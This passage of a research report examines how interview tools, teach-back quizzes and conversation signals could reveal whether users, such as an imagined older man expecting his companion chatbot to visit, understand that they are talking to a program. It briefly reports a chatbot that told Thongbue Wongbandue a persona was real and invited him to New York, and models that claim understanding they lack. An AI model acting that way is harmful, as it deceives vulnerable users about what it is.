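- About 3 percent of patients get changes in the brain, such as swelling or small bleeds, that cause symptoms like headache or confusion.
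- Between 20 and 26 percent react to the infusion, for example with fever or nausea.

The list for donanemab is similar, but with infusions every four weeks and a 6 percent risk of brain changes with symptoms. At least 80.9 percent of the experts chose each item on either list.

This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts had to choose exactly seven facts and already knew which ones were popular, so their votes were bound to converge. In the second round, none of them chose severe bleeding in the brain, which 0.7 percent of patients on lecanemab suffered, compared with 0.1 percent on placebo. Many patients would surely want to know about this risk, even though it is rare. Karneboge and colleagues insist that doctors must still explain much more than the seven facts, and that the interview only checks whether the patient has taken in the most important ones. Some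 of the experts also doubted that patients would know what "37 percent less" meant without further explanation. A patient could repeat the figure correctly without knowing how much difference the drug would make to daily life.

Few clinicians use these interviews. Karneboge and colleagues report that only 4 percent of psychiatrists use the MacCAT-T, citing a 2023 dissertation at the University of Munich. They say the interview takes 20 to 25 minutes, slightly longer than Kato and colleagues report, and that the main obstacle is the work of tailoring it to each case. They add that it relies heavily on verbal recall, which puts people with dementia at a disadvantage. In the MacCAT-CR, interviewers reduce this problem by giving people cards with the information on them. Because so few clinicians use the MacCAT-T, testing whether a chatbot could do as well as current practice means comparing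 it with a doctor's ordinary conversation.

### A five-minute screen

Researchers who must check hundreds of volunteers need a quicker test. *A new brief instrument for assessing decisional capacity for clinical research* (Jeste and colleagues, 2007) introduces the University of California, San Diego Brief Assessment of Capacity to Consent, or UBACC. It has ten questions, such as whether the study is mainly research or mainly treatment, and usually takes less than five minutes. Jeste and colleagues tested it on 127 outpatients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 30 healthy people, all of whom had heard about a simulated drug trial. They designed it to screen for people who need a fuller assessment or a better explanation.

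Each answer earns 0, 1 or 2 points, and the usual cut-off is 14.5 out of 20, so a person needs at least 15 to pass. The researchers in charge decide in advance which answers to each question would earn 0, 1 or 2 points (Molebatsi, Ng and Chiliza, *A culturally adapted brief intervention for post-traumatic stress disorder*, 2021). Interviewers may paraphrase a question that someone doesn't follow, and people can usually try again. In MESA, a large American heart study, staff may repeat the questions a person got wrong, for up to three attempts in one sitting, and the person may look at the consent form (MESA, *UBACC*, 2022).

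The screen's accuracy is uncertain. Iversen, Monroe and colleagues (2022) write in *Promoting successful participation of people living with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias* that scores above 14.5 were 89 percent sensitive and 100 percent specific for capacity. But they also write that the UBACC has twenty questions, apparently confusing the number of questions with the maximum score. In their own summary, Jeste and colleagues give no percentages and report "high sensitivity, and acceptable specificity", though "acceptable" would be an odd word for 100 percent. The two accounts would be consistent if Iversen and colleagues defined sensitivity as the share of capable people who passed, and Jeste and colleagues defined it as the share of incapable people who failed. This is a guess, and the 89 and 100 percent figures aren't safe to quote without checking which group each describes.

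The cut-off also varies between versions of the test. *SUCCEED Africa*, a study of community support for people with psychosis in four African countries, uses an adapted version in which a score of 11 or lower suggests incapacity. Even when someone scores 12 or more, the interviewer must use their own judgement and seek a second opinion if in doubt.

Xu, Fields and colleagues (2023), in *Application of a Decisional Capacity Assessment for Older Research Participants*, used the UBACC by telephone with about 130 people aged 65 and over who had some cognitive impairment. These people were being recruited for a study of a social programme, also run by telephone. Almost everyone knew that taking part was voluntary (96.2 percent) and that they would be paid (98.5 percent). But only 53.1 percent could describe a risk or discomfort, and only 12.3 percent agreed that the study might not benefit them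 at all. Some insisted that it would benefit them, even after the researchers had explained again.

That looks like the therapeutic misconception, but there are other explanations. The question contained a "not" and the right answer was "yes", which is confusing for anyone. Many participants had heard of the study from a case manager they trusted, and a lonely person who expects to enjoy friendly phone calls is probably right. In any case, the answers to different questions were too weakly related for a total score to mean much. Internal consistency, which is high when people who do well on one question also do well on the others, was 0.30, compared with 0.77 among Jeste and colleagues' patients with schizophrenia.

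The UBACC may also not measure appreciation. Five of its ten questions are meant to assess it, but when Seaman, Terhorst and colleagues (2015) gave the test to people considering taking part in Alzheimer's research, the answers fell almost entirely into a single group that reflected understanding, with no separate scale for appreciation. A similar screen for chatbot users might well miss someone who understands what chatbots are but thinks his own is an exception.

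### Knowing and thinking that you know

Asking people whether they have understood would be quicker still, but it is not an adequate test. The Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire (QuIC) shows why by testing patients' understanding and also asking them to rate it. *Quality of informed consent in cancer clinical trials* (Joffe, Cook and colleagues, 2001) reports a survey of patients in cancer trials that used the QuIC. *Patient reported measures of informed consent for clinical trials* (Gillies, Duthie and colleagues, 2018) describes the form, which patients fill in alone in about seven minutes. In Part A, the patient marks each of twenty statements about the trial "agree", "unsure" or "disagree". In Part B, the patient rates from 1 to 5 how well they understood each of fourteen topics, such as the fact that the treatment involves research.

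The useful information comes from comparing the two parts. Patients with good answers in Part A but low ratings in Part B know more than they think and mainly need reassurance. Those with low marks in both know they don't understand and are likely to ask for help. Those with wrong answers and high ratings don't realize they have misunderstood, so they have no reason to ask questions. A chatbot that asked, "Do you understand that I'm an AI?" would collect only a self-rating like those in Part B, and these patients would say yes.

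The "unsure" box is useful for a similar reason, since it separates people who know they don't know from people who are confidently wrong. The form's weakness is that nobody is there to follow up an answer, a problem Dunn and colleagues note with self-administered questionnaires generally. A patient may tick "agree" because they understood the statement or just to go along with it.

### An interview about a companion chatbot

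Suppose an app offers a companion called Rosie. To find out whether a user understands Rosie, an interviewer could first explain: "Rosie is a computer program. Nobody is typing the messages. Rosie can tell you things that aren't true, and can't come to see you. The company may keep what you write." The interviewer could then ask five questions in the style of the UBACC. These questions are illustrative, and nobody has tested them on users.

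| Question | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is Rosie? | "A computer program. There's nobody typing." | "It's an AI," and nothing more when prompted | "A girl in Leeds who works nights." |
| What sort of thing might Rosie get wrong? | "Bus times. It makes things up." | "Well, computers do go wrong." | "Nothing. She'd never lie to me." |
| Suppose Rosie offers to visit you on Sunday. What will happen on Sunday? | "Nothing. There's no one to come." | "I doubt she'd come, but I'd stay in." | "She'll come, and I'll have a cake ready." |
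| Who else might see what you write to Rosie? | "The company. It may keep it all." | "Somebody might. I couldn't tell you who." | "No one. It's just between us." |
| Rosie says your bus pass has run out. What would you do, and why? | "Ring the council, because the program could be wrong." | "Ring the council. My daughter says always ring them." | "Throw it away. Rosie would know." |

The third question tests appreciation and the fifth tests reasoning. The man who rings the council because his daughter tells him to has made a sensible decision, but he loses a point because his reason has nothing to do with Rosie. No one loses a point for calling Rosie "she", because people also call boats "she".

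Suppose an interviewer asks a user called Arthur what Rosie is. He says, "It's an AI," repeating the notice on his screen. The interviewer asks what that means. UCSF's *3-Item version of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR)* sensibly tells interviewers to prompt like this after a vague answer, before giving the information again. Arthur says, "A talking computer." He gets full marks on the questions about mistakes, privacy and the bus pass. But when the interviewer asks about Sunday, he says that Rosie will be there by three and that he has bought a cake.

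One scorer might give Arthur's answer, "a talking computer", 2 points, and a stricter one might give it 1 because he hasn't said that there is no person behind it. His total would then be 8 or 7 out of 10. A cut-off proportional to the UBACC's would be 7.25, so he would pass with the first scorer and fail with the second. Neither total shows that he expects a visitor on Sunday, which is what people need to know. The interviewer would not have learned this if they had stopped after the first question.

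The interviewer should then explain again, this time about the visit: "Rosie is only a program on your phone. Nobody will come on Sunday." If Arthur says, "Oh. I'd better take the cake to my sister's," he now has 2 points, because he had only been missing a fact. If he says, "I know it's a computer, but she promised," he has heard the fact and can repeat it, but he still doesn't apply it to Rosie. This would be a good reason to doubt his capacity to decide about a trip to meet Rosie, but not his capacity to decide whether to go on chatting.

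### What is missing when the interview moves into a chat

Kato and colleagues' patients were deciding whether to take a particular drug, whereas Arthur opened the app to pass the time. The decisions that matter, such as whether to send money or get on a train, may come up months later or never, so nobody can know at the start which facts to ask about. An interviewer can use imaginary cases, as the question about Sunday does, but Kato and colleagues deliberately avoided them, citing earlier work suggesting that people with dementia may find it hard to imagine a hypothetical situation and may be frightened or confused by one. A question about a visit from Rosie could even suggest the idea to someone who had never expected one. It might be safer to ask once a visit, a payment or a tablet has come up in the conversation.

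Scores on the MacArthur interviews also depend on the explanation given beforehand. *Testing decision-making competency of schizophrenia participants in clinical trials*, an analysis of 13 studies, reports that people with schizophrenia averaged 17.8 out of 26 on the MacCAT-CR understanding scale after an ordinary consent process and 22.3 after an enhanced one. These averages come from different studies, and only 102 of the patients had the enhanced process, so other differences may account for part of the gap. But a low score after a poor explanation is weak evidence about the person's ability to understand, and a notice on a screen is a poor explanation. The program could give a proper one in the chat, but if the user trusts Rosie more than the notice, the warning not to trust Rosie would be coming from Rosie.

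Assessors also have to do more than read out questions. Dunn and colleagues explain that a MacCAT-CR interviewer has to score each answer on the spot to know whether to ask for clarification. UC Davis' *Decision-Making Capacity Assessment Tool* (2025) recommends an assessor who is familiar with dementia or cognitive impairment and can keep monitoring the person's capacity. A language model can produce follow-up questions, but developers would have to test whether it asks the right ones and scores the answers as a trained person would. Writing the interview questions is a separate skill. When Dunn and colleagues reviewed the field, nobody had published data on whether two trained people preparing the same interview would write equivalent questions.

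An interviewer in the room can see that a patient is tired, and Kato and colleagues gave such patients a break. The interviewer can also see a woman grin as she says that Rosie is coming on Sunday and bringing the King. In a typed chat, that woman and Arthur might write the same sentence. Some interviews don't require seeing the person, and Xu and colleagues were able to conduct theirs by telephone. But text loses cues that a telephone still carries, such as hesitation, laughter and a voice in the background supplying the answers.

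Clinicians can also ask the family. Kato and colleagues checked with relatives or carers how patients were managing in daily life, and rated patients' anxiety with a questionnaire based on carers' reports. Arthur's daughter could say whether there is a cake in the kitchen. She might be a worse judge of what he understands, because in one study that Dunn and colleagues reviewed, relatives' opinions about a person's competence did not match the interview results well. Arthur may also not want her to know about Rosie, and it would be hard for a program to ask her about the cake without revealing that he talks to Rosie.

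## Chatbots that ask people to explain back what they understood

Teach-back is much simpler than a full capacity interview, which would be hard to fit into a chat. Someone explains a fact, asks the listener to put it in their own words, corrects any mistake and asks again. Nurses and doctors already do this with patients, and a program that can write an explanation and read a reply could do it with its users. Developers have built several parts of such a program, mostly for getting people's consent to medical research.

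### The steps of a machine-run check

The systematic review *Teach-back* counts a method as teach-back only if the educator checks again after clearing up a misunderstanding. A program that ran the whole loop would:

1. explain a short list of facts
2. ask the user to put them in their own words
3. score the answer against a key, which lists the facts a good answer must contain
4. explain any missing or mistaken fact again, in different words
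5. ask again about that fact
6. let the user carry on once the answer is complete, or pass them to a person after a set number of failures.

Arthur, the imaginary user, expects his companion chatbot, Rosie, to visit on Sunday. The key for his case might contain three facts: Rosie is a program, nobody types the messages, and Rosie cannot visit. If Arthur writes, "It's one of these AIs, there's no one typing," he has given the first two. The program would then explain again that Rosie cannot visit and ask him only about that.

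A nurse can score the answer in her head, but a program needs someone to write an answer key and a way to recognise correct answers worded differently from the key. The last step also requires a person to take over. A research team has staff for this, but a companion app may have nobody.

*Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) explains that teach-back is meant to check whether the professional explained clearly, not to test the listener's memory. A program could take the same approach by asking, "I'd like to check that I explained that well. How would you put it to a friend?" But if it withholds something until the user answers correctly, it is testing the user, even if it asks politely.

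Thakkar, Bhattu and Desai (2026) propose a similar loop for dental patients in *AI-Augmented Teach-Back in Dentistry*. Their version also matches the explanation to the patient's reading level, transcribes spoken answers, and gives more detail for riskier procedures. They did not run a trial, and they acknowledge that the evidence for their proposal is indirect and comes from outside dentistry.

### Whether explaining back helps

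The evidence on teach-back between people is encouraging but uneven. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a systematic review in which interactive methods did best, particularly those with feedback or teach-back. In that review, only three trials had a clinician use teach-back, or go over the results of a test, in conversation with the patient. All three improved comprehension, but two of them show how much the benefit can vary.

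Fink and colleagues (2010) studied 575 American surgical patients. When a computer prompted clinicians to have patients repeat the key facts before signing, average comprehension was 71.4 percent, against 68.2 percent without the prompt. In Finland, Kesänen and colleagues (2016) gave patients awaiting spinal surgery a test, a corrected copy of their answers, and a phone call from a nurse about what they still needed to know. These patients averaged 21.6 out of 27 on admission, compared with 15.4 for patients given only the usual teaching, and most of the difference remained six months later. They had also received more teaching, so the test itself may not account for much of the difference.

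Newer reviews are more cautious. Şenol and colleagues found nine randomised trials of teach-back for parents and others caring for children, with 1,299 participants in total. The best evidence, which they rate as moderately certain, was that teach-back helped caregivers measure medicines correctly. However, most of the trials combined it with other help, such as picture instructions or a special syringe. One trial of 85 caregivers came closer to isolating teach-back by adding it to a lesson that used visual aids, and found no significant difference in how accurately they measured out a child's toothpaste. Şenol and colleagues also report a 2026 meta-analysis of trials in adults, which found no consistent effect on knowledge.

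These trials measured whether teach-back leaves people knowing more. For a chatbot, it matters at least as much whether a poor answer identifies a user who has misunderstood. Teach-back could identify every such user and still barely raise the average knowledge score, either because few users had misunderstood or because the second explanation was no better than the first. The knowledge results, whether good or disappointing, therefore don't show how well teach-back detects misunderstanding.

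Asking people to rate their own understanding is no substitute for asking them to explain back what they understood. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a study from Romania, found that people's ratings differed from their test results. Yet in a 2021 survey of trainee doctors in American hospitals, cited in the surgical review, only 17 percent said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans back. A chatbot would at least still ask when the ward was busy.

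### A quiz before consent

*Using a chat-based informed consent tool in large-scale genomic research* (Savage, LoTempio and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot that researchers at Children's National Hospital in Washington used to get consent from families with an undiagnosed genetic condition. Families could use the chatbot or talk to a member of staff. The chatbot presented a fixed script with ready-made replies to choose from, then asked ten multiple-choice questions. After a wrong answer, it explained the right one, and it asked the missed questions again at the end. Users had to get all ten right before they could finish consenting, and the research team contacted anyone who got the same question wrong twice.

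Of the 59 people who took the quiz, 76 percent passed on the first attempt, another 20 percent passed on the second, and two failed both times. The question these families most often got wrong, and the one closest to the therapeutic misconception, was whether they would benefit from the study. Seven people missed the right answer, "Maybe, but not necessarily". Four were wrong about whether there were risks, and nobody was wrong about having to provide samples or data.

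Savage and colleagues write that the quiz accurately identified people who could not give informed consent. Their results don't establish this, because the researchers report no separate assessment of the two people who failed or the 57 who passed. The pass rate also can't be compared with one for families who talked to staff, because those families took no quiz.

Passing on the second attempt is particularly weak evidence of understanding. By then the chatbot had told the user the right answer, so even someone who had understood nothing could pass by recognising a sentence they had read a few minutes earlier. Users could also answer the last question from memory, though it seems to test whether they can apply what they know. It asked what participants can do if the study injures them, and the right answer, to contact the principal investigator, was in the script.

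*Kauro, a graph-based chatbot for high-fidelity information transmission conversations* (King, Barrick and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor with the same ten-out-of-ten rule. People write every message and every path through the conversation in advance, and users can arrange to speak to staff at any point. King and colleagues prefer this to a language model because an ethics board can approve every word and the program cannot make anything up. But Kauro can't deal with a question its designers did not foresee. It could store an answer in the user's own words, but it has no language model to judge whether that answer is right, so it can run a quiz much more easily than teach-back.

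*Augmenting research consent* (Allen, Schaefer and colleagues, 2024) suggests a compromise in which a fixed part of the system mentions every required fact at least once, and a language model expands on those facts and answers questions. That seems sensible for chatbots generally. A company could fix the sentence "Nobody can come to see you" and let the model explain it in words that are clear to Arthur.

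### Chatbots that explain but leave the test to others

Part of the benefit might come from better explanations, without any checking. *Inform the uninformed* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared a chatbot called Rumi with an ordinary online consent form, randomly assigning 238 American adults to one or the other. Rumi went through the same text section by section and answered questions from a bank of answers the researchers had checked. Rumi did not test anyone, but the researchers did afterwards. People who had used Rumi got 61 percent of the comprehension questions right, compared with 46 percent for those who had read the form.

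That is a substantial improvement, but people spent an average of almost eight minutes with Rumi and just over one minute on the form, so some of the gain may have come from slowing them down. Even with Rumi, they got about four in ten questions wrong.

People who used Rumi also trusted the researchers more, with an average rating of 5.6 out of 7 compared with 4.9. This is probably welcome in a consent process, but it could be a problem in a companion app, where a friendly, patient explanation of why Rosie can be wrong might lead the user to trust Rosie more.

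Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, went further and trained a program, NoteAid-Chatbot, to raise comprehension scores. They started with a small language model and gave it example conversations in which an educator explains a hospital discharge note. They then trained it further in conversations with a simulated patient, played by another language model. After each conversation, the simulated patient took a multiple-choice test on the note, and its score became the reward, so training made replies that led to high scores more likely. The chatbot's replies became shorter and easier to read.

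The test with people had only thirteen participants, students who played patients and spent 15 minutes learning about a real discharge note through a chat. The four taught by the chatbot got 71.9 percent of the questions right, compared with 65 percent for the five taught by another student and 75 percent for the four taught by an expert. Jang and colleagues had too few participants to test the differences statistically.

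A score from a simulated patient is also a doubtful measure of understanding. The language model playing the patient was trained on a great deal of medical text and may answer correctly despite a poor explanation. It also lacks the experiences and hopes that can affect how a real patient takes in the note, such as having lost a sister to the same disease or wanting the note to be wrong. A chatbot trained in this way may get good at conveying facts without learning anything about people who hear the facts and don't believe them.

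The students did not know whether a person or a program was teaching them. The chatbot taught four of them. Afterwards, one of the four said the educator felt human, and another was unsure. People can evidently learn a lot from a chatbot without realizing it is one.

### Which questions a program should answer

Users will often ask questions while explaining something back, and a wrong answer could create the misunderstanding that the check is supposed to find. *RESPECT* (Giorgi, Ryan and Kim, 2026), from a team at Stanford, examines when a consent chatbot should decline to answer. Its system compares each question with 36 prepared questions and answers about a study. A filter first rejects questions that appear to fall outside the consent document. For the rest, the language model GPT-4o-mini writes a reply from the three closest prepared answers.

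They tested it on 100 questions it should refuse and 36 it should answer. The first group included ambiguous questions, questions with a false premise, and requests for advice on whether to join. They use "appropriate refusal" for the share of the first group that the system refused, and "utility" for the share of the second group that it answered. For comparison, they gave the same language model the whole consent document with no filter or prepared answers, which they call direct prompting.

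| System | Appropriate refusal | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| RESPECT | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| RESPECT without the filter | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Direct prompting | 0.90 | 1.00 |

RESPECT thus refused seven more of the 100 bad questions than direct prompting did, but left about eleven of the 36 good ones unanswered. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad answer could do. Giorgi and colleagues suggest that a low-risk study might favour utility, while a dangerous one might favour refusal. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and a better one might face less of a trade-off between utility and refusal.

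However, refusal is often the wrong goal for users who have misunderstood what they are talking to. Suppose Arthur asks what time Rosie will arrive on Sunday. That question has a false premise, so a refusal would count as a success on this measure. RESPECT's standard refusal is to apologise for not knowing the answer and refer the person to the study team. Arthur might conclude from this that Rosie is coming but hasn't settled on a time. He needs somebody to tell him that she isn't coming.

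The study tested the system's answers but not any participant's understanding. Members of the research team rated the answers for accuracy, completeness and satisfaction, and mostly gave them more than 4 out of 5. They already knew the consent document, so they would have had trouble noticing when a correct answer was hard to understand. Giorgi and colleagues cite a 2026 trial in which language models did well on medical tasks on their own but did not improve the decisions of members of the public who used them.

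### Marking answers in people's own words

Teach-back depends on the third step of the loop, in which the program decides whether an answer in the user's own words is right. The evidence that language models can do this is promising but limited. Thakkar and colleagues cite a medical education study of 2,288 answers, in which a language model agreed with expert markers about as well as people do. They also cite a correlation of 0.85 between models' scores and experts', where 1 is a perfect correlation. They report both results second-hand and do not say which answers the models misjudged.

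A correlation of 0.85 between a model's scores and an expert's would not show that the two pass the same people. If the model gave every answer one point more than the expert did, the correlation would be perfect, but the model would pass people whom the expert would fail. Overall agreement can also mislead, because when 95 of 100 users have understood, a marker that passes everyone agrees with the expert 95 times but misses all five users who haven't understood, the people the check is meant to find.

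Medical students are also trying to show what they know, and they use textbook vocabulary. Arthur might write "yes love I know its all computers these days", which is hard to mark. Spoken answers add another source of error. Thakkar and colleagues report that good speech recognition gets 10 to 15 percent of the words wrong in clinical conversations, and they argue that small errors seldom matter if the meaning survives. Often it will, but missing a single sound can reverse an answer, as when a program hears "she can visit" after Arthur said "she can't visit".

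Current language models are surely good at recognising a paraphrase, so ordinary cases may cause little trouble. The hard cases are those where a person's response matches the answer key but the person has not understood.

### Reciting and applying

A user can produce such an answer by copying, because the explanation is usually still on the screen and can be repeated with a word or two changed. A marker that scores closeness to the answer key would give the copy full marks. It might give none to a man who wrote "it's like the talking clock", though he has probably understood better. The program could hide the explanation or ask again the next day, but then it would partly be testing memory, which is unfair to someone who understands when reminded.

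An open question is harder to answer by guessing than a yes-or-no question, because it hints less at the right answer. Even so, most people can tell what answer is expected when a program has just explained that it is a program.

Arthur's mistake is harder to catch because he knows what Rosie is and would pass every round of teach-back about it. To find the mistake, the program has to ask him to use that fact. The invented questions below show the difference between asking him to explain it and asking him to use it.

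| What has come up in the chat | Question that he can answer by reciting | Question that makes him apply the fact | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invitation | "Can Rosie meet you?" | "What would happen if you went to that address?" | "She might be out, it being Tuesday." |
| A request for money | "Is Rosie a person?" | "If you sent the money, who would get it?" | "Rosie, for her rent." |
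| Advice about tablets | "Can Rosie be wrong?" | "How would you find out if that dose is right?" | "I'd ask her again to make sure." |
| Chest pain | "Is anyone watching this chat?" | "What would happen after you typed that?" | "They'd send somebody round." |

The answers in the last column all show beliefs that the simpler questions would probably miss, but these questions need careful marking. If the marking key for the first question was "Nobody would meet you there", Arthur's answer, "She might be out", could pass because he has predicted the right event for the wrong reason. The program would have to ask why nobody would be there. As with the interview about Rosie, it would be safer to ask about an address only after one has come up.

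Researchers have tested somewhat similar questions, but not as part of a chatbot's own check on what users think it is. The comprehension test in the Rumi study included questions about what to do in a given situation, such as how participants could protect their privacy if someone stole the study's data. The researchers asked these multiple-choice questions after the conversation, and the answers did not change what Rumi told people. Xiao and colleagues asked only about a consent form, so their results show that such questions are practical, but not that they would uncover a belief like Arthur's.

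In some trials of teach-back with parents, researchers watched what people did as well as asking them questions. In "show-back", the parent demonstrates a skill, such as drawing up a dose of medicine, instead of describing it. In one trial reviewed by Şenol and colleagues, Carroll and colleagues (2024) combined show-back with teach-back and picture instructions for people taking a child home from hospital. About two days later, they observed these caregivers measuring the medicine at home and found fewer errors than among caregivers who had received standard counselling.

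A chatbot could use this method for some of the facts. It could ask a user to call the pharmacist about a dose before continuing, though it usually couldn't check that he had. The address is harder, because the only full demonstration would be making the journey. The program has to rely on what the user says, and it also has to detect when to ask. In Thongbue Wongbandue's case, the chatbot had invited him to New York. A program that could recognise that moment and ask what he expected to find there could also have withheld the address.

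## Signs of confusion in ordinary conversation

A companion app that asked users to explain their understanding after every message would soon lose them, so it needs to ask only when something in the conversation suggests that a user has misunderstood. People look for such signs whenever they talk to each other, and psychologists and linguists have worked out how they do it.

### How people check that they understand each other

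*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes grounding as the process by which two people both come to believe that the listener has understood a remark well enough for their current purposes. In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara says "have a car?" and answers no only after Alan says "yeah". On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan had only uttered a question until Barbara showed that she understood it.

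Barbara's "have a car?" is negative evidence, a sign that the listener has not yet understood. People also look for positive evidence, most obviously acknowledgements such as "uh huh" or a nod. The next turn is often better evidence, because an answer shows how the listener understood the question. In a Marx Brothers exchange that Clark and Brennan quote, Miss Dimple asks Chico where she can get hold of him, and he replies that he is ticklish. She sees at once that he has misunderstood, and asks where he lives. The most basic evidence is continued attention. A speaker who sees the listener look puzzled or turn away will usually stop and try again.

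In conversational repair, people fix communication problems, for example by asking for clarification or rephrasing. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) compared 12 languages and found that listeners signalled a problem about once every 1.4 minutes on average.

Speakers only need to understand each other "well enough for their current purposes," so a user's confusion about what a chatbot is may never come up. Arthur, the imaginary user who expects his companion chatbot Rosie to visit on Sunday, could discuss football and bus times with Rosie for months and ground every remark. They might never establish whether Rosie is a person, because nothing in those conversations depends on it.

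Grounding can even reinforce a mistake. Suppose Arthur asks a program what time Rosie will arrive and it replies, "By three!" By the ordinary standards of conversation, a fitting answer is good evidence that the question made sense. In *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, a synthesis of research from nine fields, Abbaschian (2026) warns that apparent acceptance can mask a misunderstanding and that people readily take silence for agreement. When Thongbue Wongbandue asked whether Billie was real, the chatbot explicitly told him she was.

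### What typed chat keeps

Relevant next turns, clarification requests and repairs all appear in typed chat. If a user answers a question about his tablets with a remark about the weather, a program can detect the mismatch as easily as a person could. Acknowledgements are less common in chat because typing "ok" takes more effort than nodding, so a user who sends none may have understood perfectly.

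In text chat, gaze and puzzled looks disappear, and hesitation becomes hard to interpret. Abbaschian cites a survey of ten languages in which the median gap between speakers' turns was between zero and 300 milliseconds. In speech, a listener could therefore take two seconds of silence after "So you know I'm a computer?" as a possible sign of confusion. In a chat, two minutes of silence may only mean that the user has stepped away. An app could record how long users pause and what they delete before sending, but a language model that receives only the finished message has no access to either.

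In *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, Corti and Gillespie (2016) had people converse with Cleverbot, an early chatbot. People made fewer attempts to repair misunderstandings when they read its replies on a screen than when they heard a human speak them aloud. They also made fewer attempts when they knew that a program was producing the words than when they did not.

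Cleverbot was far less fluent than current chatbots, so the size of the effect may have changed. If the pattern still holds, a user who never questions a reply may know he is talking to a machine and see no point in correcting it, while a user who keeps asking what Rosie meant may be treating Rosie as a person. A program that counted repairs as signs of confusion about what it is could misjudge both users.

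### Who corrects whom

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) measured repair in three collections of typed conversations. WildChat and the logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat record people using AI systems, while in MultiWOZ one person played the assistant for another. A language model labelled each turn, and its labels agreed reasonably well with those of three of the researchers.

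Repairs and reformulations made up about 23 percent of users' turns with the AI systems, but only about 7 percent when a person played the assistant. The tasks differed, so the systems may not account for the whole difference. Users clarified in 6 percent of their turns, and the models in 2 percent. In 45 percent of their turns, the models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for. They also very often said things like "I understand", which Shaikh and colleagues say gave a false sense of understanding.

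Misunderstandings tended to persist. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn would address a misunderstanding was 12 percent at the start of a conversation, and 30 percent if the previous turn had done so. The researchers also trained a model to predict misunderstandings from the user's message alone. It scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a message often gives little indication that a misunderstanding will follow.

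The researchers then built RIFTS, a test of 1,740 prompts, to see whether models ask a question when they need to and otherwise just answer. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 23 percent on average. These models responded appropriately to almost all the prompts that needed no question, but to only about 2 percent of the others. They are old models, and the failure was partly due to their default behavior, since Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 54 percent when the researchers used a predictor to decide when to instruct it to ask.

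Most of this repair corrects a program's misunderstanding of the user, which is not the kind of misunderstanding this report is about. In Shaikh and colleagues' example, a user says he meant JavaScript, not Python. He knows what he wants and has noticed that the program got it wrong. The logs are therefore much better evidence of how often programs misread people than of how often people misunderstand programs.

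In an article on chatbots and repair, Ole Pütz argues that chatbots manage conversational trouble by using feedback from their human partners rather than by understanding what is going on. If he is right, a chatbot has very little evidence that a user is mistaken when the user has no complaint.

### Repeated prompts and requests for clarification

In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) looked for two signs that users had trouble understanding an AI's replies: repeating an earlier prompt, and asking for clarification because a reply was confusing. They analysed more than 84,000 conversations about money or health that Americans had held with ChatGPT or Gemini between July and October 2025. The users had agreed to share their histories for payment.

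To find repeats, their program strips out punctuation and common words, trims word endings, and compares each prompt with every earlier one in the conversation:

similarity = the largest of (sequence, Jaccard, 0.85 × containment)

"Sequence" measures how similar the two strings of characters are, from 0 to 1. "Jaccard" is the number of words the prompts share divided by the number of different words in the two together. "Containment" divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in whichever prompt has fewer. A prompt counts as a repeat if its similarity to any earlier prompt is at least 0.72, a threshold the researchers chose after checking examples by hand in a pilot study.

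Suppose Arthur asks, "What time is Rosie coming on Sunday?" and later types, "Rosie Sunday, what time?" After common words are removed, the first prompt has four words (time, Rosie, coming, Sunday) and the second has three of them. The Jaccard score is 3/4, or 0.75. Containment is 3/3, which is multiplied by 0.85 to give 0.85. That is the largest of the three numbers, so the program records a repeat. Arthur did ask twice, but the score would be the same if he had asked about a delivery.

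The formula would also miss repeats of a more important question, "Are you real?" The program ignores any prompt with fewer than two content words, to avoid counting remarks such as "yes please", and "Are you real?" presumably has only one.

For the second sign, the researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to label individual messages. One label marked difficulty with the subject, as when a user asks what a term means, and the other marked difficulty with the AI's reply, as in "I don't get your answer". A message could have both labels or neither. On examples held back from training, the classifier scored 0.971 on macro-F1. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged messages that were flagged correctly, with recall, the share of messages that should have been flagged that the classifier did flag. "Macro" means that each label counts equally in the average.

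That score probably overstates how well the classifier works. Real complaints about confusing replies were scarce, so the researchers had GPT-5.5 write more. About 78 percent of the examples of this kind (1,160 of 1,482) were synthetic, while all 4,248 examples with neither label were real. The classifier could therefore have scored well partly by learning to distinguish GPT-5.5's prose from ordinary people's, which would not help with real conversations. A fairer test would use only real messages.

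The study gives no overall rate for either sign but reports how the odds change with the user's purpose. In conversations about money, people trying to learn about a subject had about 2.6 times the odds of asking for clarification after a confusing reply, compared with people without that purpose. For people looking up a simple fact, the odds were about a quarter lower. Learners naturally ask more questions, and good teachers usually hope they will. A request for clarification shows that someone has met a difficulty and is dealing with it.

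The signs also varied by product. Gemini users had roughly four times the odds of repeating a prompt as ChatGPT users, even after the researchers controlled for the topic, the purpose and features of the replies such as their length. The users had chosen their own chatbots, so this doesn't show that Gemini was more confusing. But a developer who used one product's conversations to set a threshold for flagging confusion could not assume that it would work on another's.

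### When a user's statements don't fit together

A user who has misunderstood may say something that conflicts with what he said before. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) tests whether language models detect such conflicts when the user doesn't point them out. In the main example, a man asks for help planning a trip for his wife and children. Later he asks to add a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show, without saying what the children will do.

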